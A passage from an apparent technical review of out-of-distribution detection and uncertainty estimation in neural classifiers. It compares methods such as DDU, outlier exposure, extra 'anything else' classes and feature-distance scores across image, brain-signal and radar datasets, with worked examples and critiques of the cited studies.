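Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), from Mukhoti and colleagues in 2021, keeps the usual output layer. After training a network with spectral normalisation, it fits a separate normal distribution to the features of each class. It treats a new input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under all of these distributions. The entropy of the ordinary prediction measures ambiguity. DDU can therefore separate the two kinds of uncertainty that normalised entropy combines. For example, a blurred speed-limit sign that could be a 30 or an 80 would have high density and high entropy. Liu and colleagues consider DDU too computationally demanding for tasks with very many classes. With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix for a single class has about 4.2 million entries, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

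### Unfamiliar brain signals

Methods developed on photographs may not work on other data. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) tested DUQ, DDU and five other methods on brain-computer interfaces. These devices use scalp electrodes to detect which movement a person is making or imagining, such as closing the left hand, and turn it into a command. If the person does something else, the device should do nothing.

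Each of the three datasets has four classes of movement or rest. The group trained a separate network for each person on three of the classes, then tested whether the network was more uncertain about the fourth. They repeated this, leaving out each class in turn. The table gives the median AUROC for each dataset.

| | 9 people | 12 people | 62 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
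| Deep ensemble (5 networks) | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| Energy score (based on the size of the logits) | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.673 |
| Ordinary network | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| DDU | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| DUQ | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.472 |

Averaged over the datasets, dropout was significantly better than every other method, and DUQ and DDU were significantly worse than the other five. On the largest dataset, these two were slightly worse than chance. The ordinary network's confidence, which required no extra work, was a better guide than distance in its feature space.

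Mulder and colleagues attribute the general difficulty to noise, because brain recordings are so ambiguous that the networks are often uncertain about familiar classes too. For most methods, detection improved as the network became better at its ordinary task. On the largest dataset, the rank correlation between detection and task performance was 0.83 for dropout but −0.05 for DDU. With DDU, features that were better for telling three movements apart evidently did not place a fourth movement farther from the training data.

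However, the group did not test SNGP, and they did not fully test DUQ or DDU. They trained DUQ on top of a finished network, so it could not shape the features or prevent their collapse as its inventors intended. They also tuned DUQ on the first person in each dataset and used the same settings for everyone else, although brain signals vary widely between people. For DDU, they applied spectral normalisation to only one layer of the network that supplied the features.

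## Adding a class for inputs that resemble nothing in the training data

SNGP, DUQ and DDU are trained only on familiar inputs. Another approach is to also train the classifier on examples of unfamiliar inputs, with an added class for them. A road-sign classifier would then choose between "stop", "lorries prohibited" and "neither". Nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs the classifier will encounter, so how well this works depends on where the examples come from. The simplest source is random noise, which *ContraMap* (Le and Zhi, 2026) uses to train the classifier behind a robot's map.

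### What the extra class learns

Suppose the training inputs come from two sources, real data and noise, with a noise examples for every real one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x came from the noise is

p(noise | x) = a × (noise density at x) / (a × (noise density at x) + (real density at x))

A classifier trained on enough examples approximates the probability that an input is noise rather than real data. If the noise is spread evenly over a range of inputs, this probability rises wherever real data become rarer within that range.

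Suppose the real data follow a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, and an equal number of noise examples are spread evenly between −50 and 50. The noise density is then 0.01.

| Input | Density of real data | Probability of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.99 |

These values also depend on the engineer's choices. With one noise example for every 40 real ones, the probability at 4 is only 0.65, and at 3 it is 0.05. Le and Zhi therefore claim only that the extra class ranks inputs by uncertainty, not that its probability is calibrated.

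The argument assumes that the density of real data falls as the mean distance to the training data grows. Mean distance is the 2022 SNGP definition of distance, and it treats an empty gap between two clusters as close to the data. The method itself doesn't have this fault. If the real data form two tight clusters around −3 and 3, their density at 0 is almost zero, so the extra class gets nearly all the probability there.

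Like DDU, an extra class can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The classifier splits its probability between the known classes when an ambiguous input resembles many training examples, and assigns most of it to the extra class when an input is far from all the training data.

The argument fails outside the range of the noise. At 60, the noise density is zero and the normal density is tiny but positive, so the formula gives the noise a probability of 0. A real classifier has no examples of either kind there, so its output depends on how it extrapolates. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends a source of unfamiliar examples that covers the whole input space.

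### Noise in a robot's map

Noise is unusually well suited to robot maps. Each input is a location with two or three coordinates, and the mapped area has known edges, so the noise can cover all of it. The training data are locations that the robot's laser measured as free or occupied. Le and Zhi describe each location by its squared exponential similarities to several thousand fixed reference points. For flat maps, they scatter as many noise points over the area as there are real ones and label them "uncertain". Places that the laser never reached, such as the space behind a wall, contain only noise points.

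Bayesian Hilbert maps use the same kind of features as ContraMap but average over many plausible weights. In a comparison on five maps, the two methods were about equally good at telling occupied locations from free ones, with AUROCs that differed by less than 0.006 on every map. ContraMap trained in 1.9 to 3.2 seconds, compared with 288 to 790 seconds for the Bayesian maps. ContraMap computed a whole map in less than 0.8 seconds, compared with 65 to 406 seconds for the Bayesian maps.

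Le and Zhi did not time ContraMap against Gaussian process maps, although they argue for a faster method partly because those maps take so much computation. They compared ContraMap with an exact Gaussian process only visually, on three toy datasets. Its uncertainty looked more like the Gaussian process's than the uncertainty from SNGP, dropout or deep ensembles did.

The extra class did not make the maps less accurate. In a test of labelling objects in three dimensions, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 0.810 to 0.841 outdoors and from 0.662 to 0.669 indoors. On cluttered tabletops, ContraMap's overlap was 0.485, slightly below the 0.499 of V-PRISM, a Bayesian method, but ContraMap reconstructed a scene in 3.8 seconds, while V-PRISM took 230.

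The evidence for the uncertainty estimates is much weaker, because Le and Zhi judged them by eye. They did not measure how often the map was wrong where the extra class had a high probability. In the tabletop scenes, large amounts of noise made the reconstructions worse, so Le and Zhi cut the noise to 2.5% of the amount of real data and placed it mostly near objects. The noise then also becomes rarer away from the objects, so the formula no longer guarantees that uncertainty rises with distance.

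### Why noise works poorly for photographs

Ten thousand noise points are enough to cover a map 100 metres square, with an average of one per square metre, but far too few to cover the space of possible CIFAR images. A CIFAR photograph has 3,072 numbers, three for each of its 1,024 pixels. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10⁹²⁵ possible images, and nearly all of them would look like coloured speckle. A network can learn to recognise speckle without learning anything about photographs of unfamiliar objects. In the ACET results, detection of noise was likewise almost perfect, but detection of classroom photographs did not improve.

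Bitterwolf and colleagues connect this to the older idea of estimating the density of the training data and treating low-density inputs as unfamiliar. When the noise is uniform, its density is constant, so the formula above ranks inputs in the same order as the density of real data. Perfect density estimates would therefore detect unfamiliar images no better than a perfect classifier for telling photographs from uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues see no reason to expect such a classifier to help detect photographs of other classes.

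### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) found in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* that adding noise to the training images did not teach a network to recognise new kinds of unfamiliar image. They replaced the noise with a large collection of real images or texts from outside the task. Their method, outlier exposure, doesn't need an extra class. The network trains on its labelled examples as usual, and an added penalty pushes it towards giving every known class equal probability on the examples from outside the task.

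Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that a perfectly trained network would then follow the formula from the worst-case argument for SNGP, which mixes the learned prediction with an even split across the classes. With ten classes, a learned prediction of 0.95 and a 0.2 probability that the input is familiar, the result is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27. Liu and colleagues had to assume this probability was known, whereas outlier exposure estimates it from examples. However, all the foreign examples come from the chosen collection, and the inputs that a robot meets may be quite different.

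An extra class trained on the same foreign images estimates the same probability, so the two methods should perform similarly. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with foreign photographs from OpenImages, a public collection. For each network, they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images also accepted, so lower is better. In the last column, the score is the highest probability of any known class instead of the probability of the extra class.

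| Network and unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Extra class | Extra class, scored by best known class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of seven sets | 53.0 | 15.2 | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-10, shown CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 72.0 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100, average of six sets | 67.6 | 35.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100, shown CIFAR-10 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 84.5 |

The averages improved greatly, partly because the methods accepted almost none of the noise images or classrooms. On images from the other CIFAR collection, the extra class did worse than ordinary training, probably because these images look more like the familiar ones than like OpenImages. The score in the last column does better because it is high only for images that seem familiar and clearly fit one class. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend this score when the unfamiliar inputs are not known in advance.

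### An extra class that must win far away

In a ReLU network, an ordinary extra class does not solve the problem of high confidence far from the training data. One class's logit still ends up far ahead of the others, and it need not be the extra one. Rashid and colleagues solve this by calculating the extra class's logit from the squares of the last layer's features g₁, g₂ and so on:

extra logit = w₁g₁² + w₂g₂² + … + b

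They force all the weights w to be positive. The known classes still use ordinary weighted sums of the features.

No known class can approach a probability of 1, whatever kind of network produces the features. To do so, its logit would have to exceed the extra class's logit by a margin that grows without limit. The extra logit never falls below b, so the known class's logit would have to grow without limit, which requires at least one feature to do the same. But the extra logit includes the square of that feature, which eventually outgrows the weighted sum that gives the known class's logit.

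For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues prove the stronger result that the network predicts the extra class for almost any input scaled up far enough. Their theorem assumes that no two features grow at the same rate, an assumption that fails whenever two ReLU units both output zero. However, one growing feature is enough for the argument to hold.

The theorem doesn't give the distance from the training data at which the extra class becomes the most probable. Suppose that a network has a single feature g, whose largest value in the training data is 2. The known classes have logits 3g and −3g, and the extra class has 0.1g² − 5. At g = 30, the network still gives the first class a probability of 0.993. The extra class becomes the most probable only above about g = 31.6. If the weight on g² were 1 instead of 0.1, this would happen above about g = 4.2. Rashid and colleagues therefore also train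 the extra class on 300,000 foreign images, which can make it the most probable class closer to the training data.

They measured detection the same way as Bitterwolf and colleagues. "Scaled noise" is random noise multiplied by 10,000. "Other images" is an average over six sets, four of photographs (including one of clothing) and two of ordinary noise.

| Network and unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Plain extra class | Squared extra class |
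|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, scaled noise | 99.4 | 99.4 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| House numbers, other images | 23.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, scaled noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, other images | 51.1 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100, scaled noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, other images | 77.2 | 60.2 | 27.5 | 25.9 |

The squared class rejected all the scaled noise, as the theorem predicts. The plain class's results on this noise, averaged over five runs, have error margins of 20 points, as we would expect if it rejected all the noise in some runs and none in the others. Without the squares, chance seems to determine which class the classifier picks far from the data.

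On the other images, the plain and squared classes did about equally well, so the improvement there came mostly from the foreign training images. Neither class helped the CIFAR-100 network reject CIFAR-10 images, about 80% of which it accepted with every method in the table. The squared class did help the CIFAR-10 network reject CIFAR-100 images, reducing the share it accepted from 58.8% to 27.3%, whereas the extra class of Bitterwolf and colleagues had made this worse. The choice of foreign images may explain the difference. Rashid and colleagues used a substitute for 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection the CIFAR photographs came from, which has since been withdrawn because of offensive content.

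The squared class also lowered the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 77.3% to 71.9%. Adding the class to an already trained network and retraining briefly kept the accuracy at 76.8%, but the network then accepted 39.5% of the other images instead of 25.9%.

Extra classes can also take probability from the correct class when a photograph is corrupted, because a cat in fog, for example, may resemble the foreign images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, classifiers with either extra class were less well calibrated than those trained with outlier exposure.

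### Confidence at different feature distances

A classifier that recognises foreign inputs can itself be overconfident on inputs outside its own training distribution. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) studied this in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They pasted objects from other photographs into street photographs and trained a small network to decide which pixels belonged to a foreign object. For each small patch of the picture, this network received 1,024 features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network.

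They compared a standard classifier with one that outputs separate amounts of evidence for "foreign" and "familiar":

p(foreign) = (foreign evidence + 1) / (foreign evidence + familiar evidence + 2)

With 18 units of foreign evidence and no familiar evidence, the probability that the input is foreign is 0.95. With only 0.2 units of foreign evidence and still no familiar evidence, it is 0.55, so the probability moves towards 0.5 when there is little evidence.

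Hölle and colleagues then grouped the features of test images by their distance, measured as an angle, from the nearest class average in the training data. In the groups least like the training data, the standard classifier gave "foreign" a higher average probability than the evidence-based one did, which they call overconfident.

The averages are not enough to support that conclusion. Features far from every known class are often foreign, so a high probability could be correct. Checking this would require comparing the probability with the actual share of foreign pixels in each group.

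The one-dimensional example from Hölle and colleagues has the same weakness. Familiar and foreign inputs follow normal distributions centred on −0.4 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 1. They criticise the standard classifier for being confident far from the training data, but for an input of 6, the exact probability of "foreign" is 0.992. This confidence is a mistake only if the foreign inputs encountered in use differ from those in training. It is reasonable to worry about that when the foreign training examples are cut-out objects pasted onto streets.

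The false alarm rates are better evidence. When thresholds were set to catch 95% of foreign pixels, the standard classifier wrongly flagged an average of 4.41% of familiar pixels across five test sets, while the evidence-based one flagged 2.50%. The largest improvement, from 6.63% to 1.20%, came on a set of real road obstacles such as boxes and pallets, which are very different from the pasted objects.

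## When an unfamiliar input looks familiar to the classifier

Except for those that train on foreign examples, the methods so far assume that an unfamiliar input will either have features far from the training data or leave the classifier unsure how to label it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on its own classes guarantees neither. It learns the features that separate those classes from each other, and an unfamiliar object can have those features too. They consider this a flaw in the whole approach that better scores or larger models cannot fix.

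### Dogs shown to a network that knows cats

Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on the airplane, cat and truck classes from CIFAR-10. It classified these with 95% accuracy. They then gave it images of dogs and plotted the features along the two directions in which they varied most. The dog features overlapped almost entirely with the cat features.

This is a case of feature collapse. Muzzle length would help tell the two animals apart, but measuring it would not correct any mistakes on the training images, so training does not produce a feature for it.

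To measure how far the dogs were from the training data, the group used Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the training features vary in each direction. For an image with features z, a class with average features μ, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes the variation around the average, it is

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

If the features are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance calculated after dividing each feature's difference from the average by that feature's standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 for one feature and 1 for another. An image 10 units from the average along the first feature and an image 10 units away along the second both have a Euclidean distance of 10, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 10.

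An image's score is its distance from the nearest class average. For the dogs, this gave an AUROC of 0.537, so a dog was farther away than a familiar image in only 54% of comparisons.

A classifier computes its confidence from the same features it uses to choose a label, so confidence doesn't help separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones when their features overlap. A second, smaller network trained only on automobiles and trucks labelled clear photographs of dogs as trucks, nearly as confidently as it labelled real trucks. The Oxford classifiers' confident answers on the 70 km/h sign were a milder case of the same problem.

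### Two faults of feature distance

Three classes are very few, so Li and colleagues also examined four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD (photographs from other ImageNet categories), iNaturalist (plants and animals), and Textures.

They first asked how many unfamiliar images any method could detect from these features. For each network and collection, they trained a linear classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using labelled features from both. It still made errors on the harder collections. They call these errors irreducible because no distance measure can separate images whose features are indistinguishable.

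"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a linear detector can only draw a flat boundary. If the unfamiliar features formed a ring around the familiar ones, this detector would do no better than chance, but distance from the centre would separate the two groups perfectly. The detector's errors therefore estimate the overlap but don't set a strict limit on it.

The second fault affects images that do differ from the training data, but only in a few directions. Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated features, and unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones in one of them, by three standard deviations. An unfamiliar image is farther from the average than a familiar one in 97% of comparisons using that feature alone. This falls to about 67% when Mahalanobis distance uses all 100 features, because random variation in the other 99 hides the difference.

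To measure how much this hurts detection, Li and colleagues chose the directions with hindsight. They took the directions in which familiar and unfamiliar features together varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it almost closed the gap to the detector trained with the correct answers.

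A robot doesn't have this hindsight, and the useful directions differed between collections. For the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made Textures and iNaturalist harder to detect. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are more elaborate scores, designed to identify the useful directions from familiar data alone. On ImageNet-OOD, they hardly improved detection for the vision transformers, and sometimes made it worse.

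### Uncertainty about the label

Scores based on confidence measure label uncertainty (doubt about which known class fits the input), but detection requires knowing whether the input came from the training distribution.

A photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard can fit three ImageNet classes equally well, so a network should be uncertain about its label even though it is an ordinary ImageNet photograph. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images, and the networks were more uncertain about them than about other familiar images. When only these images represented the training distribution, the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

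A classifier can also be confident about the label of an unfamiliar image. The networks were about as confident on photographs of striped textures as on familiar photographs, so detecting the textures by confidence was close to chance. Across 14 networks and the three collections, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

### Larger models, ensembles and added classes

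Larger networks accepted fewer unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-OOD, the share accepted fell from 77% for a standard 50-layer network to 56% for the largest version of the pretrained network DINOv2, and on Textures it fell from 66% to 48%. But even with the largest network's features, the detector trained with the answers had an error of more than 5 points on ImageNet-OOD, and the ordinary scores did much worse. Li and colleagues also point out that some of the best networks in a wider comparison had been pretrained on the larger image collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, so the test images were hardly unfamiliar to them.

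Their more theoretical objection to ensembles and Bayesian methods is that these estimate epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited pictures of the known classes, all plausible models would agree and the uncertainty would vanish, although unfamiliar objects would still exist. The group illustrated this by training a Bayesian last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a layer with a single set of weights. The IVM's growing confidence with larger active sets was a related effect.

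This argument depends on the family of models. A linear last layer has a fixed number of weights, and once the data determine them, they determine its output for every input. But with a Gaussian process classifier that uses a squared exponential kernel of fixed length scale, adding a thousand pictures of known classes barely changes the uncertainty about an input ten length scales away from all of them. This doesn't help with the dogs, because they are not far from the known classes in feature space.

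Li and colleagues consider an added class for "anything else" the most natural solution, but only if its examples resemble the foreign inputs the classifier will meet. They trained a network on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which the group describe as closer to the known classes. They measured closeness with a language model, apparently from the names of the classes. This measure is rough, since "mouse" may be close to "keyboard" because both words refer to computer equipment, even though the mice in the pictures are animals.

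### What introspection requires instead

An introspective classifier should be uncertain where it is likely to be wrong. It does not need to identify every input from outside the training distribution, because detecting such inputs is a different task from predicting its own errors.

| Input | Should a detector of foreign inputs flag it? | Should an introspective classifier be uncertain? |
|---|---|---|
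| A dog that the classifier labels "cat" | Yes | Yes |
| A cat in fog that it reliably labels "cat" | Yes | No |
| A blurred speed-limit sign that could be a 30 or an 80 | No | Yes |
| A clear photograph of a cat | No | No |

The tasks conflict in the two middle rows. Suppose a classifier sees 900 familiar images and 100 foreign ones, and is right on 90% of the familiar images. If the foreign images show unknown classes, the classifier makes 190 errors, and a perfect detector of foreign inputs finds 100 of them. If the foreign images are sketches of known classes and the classifier labels 80 of them correctly, it makes 110 errors. The same detector then finds only 20 errors and rejects 80 correct answers.

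Some of the failures that Li and colleagues report are therefore not failures of introspection. Uncertainty about the photograph of the desk is appropriate, because any one of its labels may be counted as wrong. Their language example may not be a failure of introspection either. They tested a network that decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, using SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted about 95% of these. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the network may be right about most of the pairs, in which case its confidence would be justified. To find out, we would need to know the network's accuracy on SNLI as well as its confidence.

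Li and colleagues say that many users would rather have a classifier that correctly classifies noisy pictures or scans from another hospital than one that only flags them. They found that outlier exposure reduced a network's accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of its own classes, so training a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs can make it worse at classifying such images.

The dogs remain a serious problem on either standard, because a network that confidently labels a dog as a truck has failed both to detect a foreign input and to predict its own error. If introspection means expressing more uncertainty far from the training data, the network might even pass, provided the dog's features are close enough to those of a training image. Distance in feature space is the wrong evidence for detecting unknown classes that share the features of known ones.

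### Distance to class averages in images of ships

Distance can still be more useful than confidence. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) tested six pretrained networks on satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. They kept each network fixed and trained only a small classifier on its features. In each test, they left one type of ship out of the training data and checked whether the system could tell it from the other two.

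They used two Euclidean distances, one to the nearest class average, also called a prototype, and one to the average of all training images. The table compares their AUROCs with those of ordinary confidence and of dropout, which here means how much the repeated predictions vary. Each AUROC comes from whichever of the six networks did best with that score.

| Unknown type | Low confidence | Dropout | Distance to nearest class average | Distance to overall average |
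|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FUSARShip** | | | | |
| Cargo | 0.629 | 0.517 | 0.596 | 0.554 |
| Fishing | 0.421 | 0.490 | 0.663 | 0.581 |
| Tanker | 0.425 | 0.502 | 0.879 | 0.862 |
| **OpenSARShip** | | | | |
| Cargo | 0.458 | 0.498 | 0.579 | 0.556 |
| Fishing | 0.750 | 0.520 | 0.829 | 0.837 |
| Tanker | 0.584 | 0.515 | 0.480 | 0.487 |

Distance to the nearest class average beat confidence in four of the six tests, sometimes by a wide margin. When tankers were the unknown type in FUSARShip, every network was more confident about them than about the ship types it was trained on, and using distance corrected this. But distance was slightly worse than chance for tankers in the other dataset. The figures also depend on choosing the best network separately for each cell, which requires knowing the answers, so an engineer should expect lower figures in practice.

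Awais and colleagues also tested whether the distances predicted the classifiers' errors when all three types were known. Here an AUROC of 0.5 means that wrong answers were no farther from the class averages than right ones. Across the six networks, the AUROC for distance to the nearest class average ranged from 0.425 to 0.569 on FUSARShip and from 0.427 to 0.493 on OpenSARShip. The contrast is clearest for a network called Prithvi, whose distances on FUSARShip detected unknown tankers with an AUROC of 0.879 but predicted errors on known ships with an AUROC of only 0.477.

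Suppose two classes have averages at −1 and 1 on a single feature, with the boundary between them at 0. An image at 0 is 1 unit from both averages, and an image at 3 is 2 units from the nearest one. The classifier is much more likely to be wrong about the first image, but its prediction for the second looks less reliable if we judge by distance to the nearest average.

When the group trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on the other, the same distance predicted errors well for some networks and badly for others, with AUROCs from 0.351 to 0.756. They recommend distances to averages as the main signal when unknown classes may appear. Their results support this, with reservations about tankers, but do not support using these distances to judge answers about known ships.

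### Using both distances

In the example with two averages, the missing information is the image's distance from the decision boundary. Liu and colleagues argue that engineers should treat this distance and the distance to the training data as equally important. They recommend distance to the boundary for finding ambiguous inputs when all inputs come from the training distribution, and distance to the training data when the inputs are likely to shift and the worst case matters.

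SNGP combines a logit, which reflects distance to the boundary, with a variance, which rises with distance from the training data. With two classes, a logit of 4 and a variance of 0.1 give a confidence of 0.98. An ambiguous input near the training data might have a logit of 0.2 and the same variance, for a confidence of 0.55. An input far from the training data might have a logit of 4 and a variance of 10, for a confidence of 0.86. Confidence therefore falls when an input is close to the boundary or far from the training data. But a dog whose features match a cat's gets the same logit and variance as the cat, so its confidence is still 0.98. This fits the CIFAR results, where SNGP hardly helped with unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones.

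Li and colleagues tried a simpler combination, putting a network's Mahalanobis and confidence scores on the same scale and adding them. This improved detection of Textures for some networks, so the two scores do not always miss the same images. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, the sum had no clear advantage over the better of the two scores.

### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

Many practical classifiers are trained on only one kind of image, such as satellite pictures or slides of tissue. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) found that these classifiers often don't rate even a photograph of a cat as very unfamiliar. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, such a classifier can accept more than half of the images from a completely different source.

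Their explanation resembles the one for the dogs. Every satellite picture shows the ground from above, so features that record this viewpoint don't help distinguish forests from rivers, and training weakens them. In six of the group's eight datasets, the variation in a network's 2,048 features was concentrated in about as many directions as there were classes. Unfamiliar images differed from familiar ones in the remaining directions, but only by tiny amounts.

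Mahalanobis distance should magnify such differences because it divides by small standard deviations, but people add a constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, and this weakens the effect. For example, if a direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, a difference of 0.05 should contribute 25 to the squared distance. With a constant of 0.01 added to the variance, it contributes only about 0.25.

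Yang and colleagues address the problem during training, using DINOv2 as a teacher. They remove from the teacher's features the directions that separate the known classes, then train the new network to predict what remains while it learns its ordinary task. They discard the teacher after training. With a 50-layer network, the share of images from other sources accepted as familiar fell by an average of 11.6 percentage points when familiarity was measured by Mahalanobis distance, and by 12.9 when it was measured by distance to the nearest neighbours. Accuracy on the ordinary task stayed the same or improved slightly.

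So a classifier can avoid losing useful features, though doing so took information from outside the training data. This is consistent with the argument of Li and colleagues, who mainly criticize classifiers that learn only from their own classes.

The teacher's results show that better features don't fully solve the problem. With DINOv2's features, only 1.09% of images from other sources passed as familiar, but 81.21% of images of unknown classes from the same source did. A network can reliably detect that a picture is not a satellite image and still miss most images of land types it was never trained on.

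### The choice of distance

Different distances can give different results on the same features. In the earlier example, Mahalanobis distance gives all 100 features equal weight. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and the other 99 have standard deviations of 0.1, Euclidean distance depends almost entirely on the first. When unfamiliar images differ by three standard deviations in that feature, the AUROC rises from 0.67 with Mahalanobis distance to 0.97 with Euclidean distance. When they differ in one of the other features instead, switching to Euclidean distance lowers the AUROC to about 0.5.

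Li and colleagues found a real case where Euclidean distance was better. They gradually changed the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance until the distance treated all directions alike, which made it Euclidean. With each step, the matrix described the familiar features less accurately, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. Mahalanobis distance may be better for a classifier trained on satellite pictures, because the informative directions there are the ones with little variation. Choosing reliably between the two distances requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

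Both distances also assume that each class forms a simple cloud around its average. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid this assumption with a measure called lens depth. For a new input, they take pairs of training examples from the same class and calculate the share of pairs in which the input is closer to both examples than the two examples are to each other. This share is high in the middle of the class and falls to zero far from it.

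They measure closeness along paths that hop from one training example to another. They raise the length of each hop to a chosen power and add the results. With a power of 3, one hop of length 10 counts as 1,000, while ten hops of length 1 add up to 10. The shortest path by this measure therefore follows the data, even around a curve.

On two classes shaped like interlocking moons, Mahalanobis distance failed badly and Euclidean distance did somewhat better, but lens depth followed the shape of the data closely. All three used the same network's features, so in this case the features had kept the necessary information and the simpler distances did not capture it.

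The differences were smaller on real images. For a network trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.971 with lens depth, 0.943 with Euclidean distance and 0.942 with Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis figure comes from another group's experiment, so the 0.001 gap between it and the Euclidean figure means little. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, lens depth scored 0.936 and distance to the nearest neighbours 0.926. The nearest-neighbour method scored 0.959 in its original paper, which used a different network, so the choice of network can matter more than the choice of distance.

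Nguyen and colleagues argue that lens depth also indicates how far to trust a prediction. They mixed 10,000 pictures of clothing with 10,000 pictures of digits, counted every answer on a digit as wrong, and rejected the images with the lowest depth first. Accuracy on the remaining images rose steadily. But the network was about 92% accurate on clothing, so around 93% of all the errors were on digits. A score that ranked every digit below all the clothing, but ranked the clothing at random, would raise accuracy from 46% to 92% after half of the images were rejected, even though it couldn't predict the network's mistakes on clothing.
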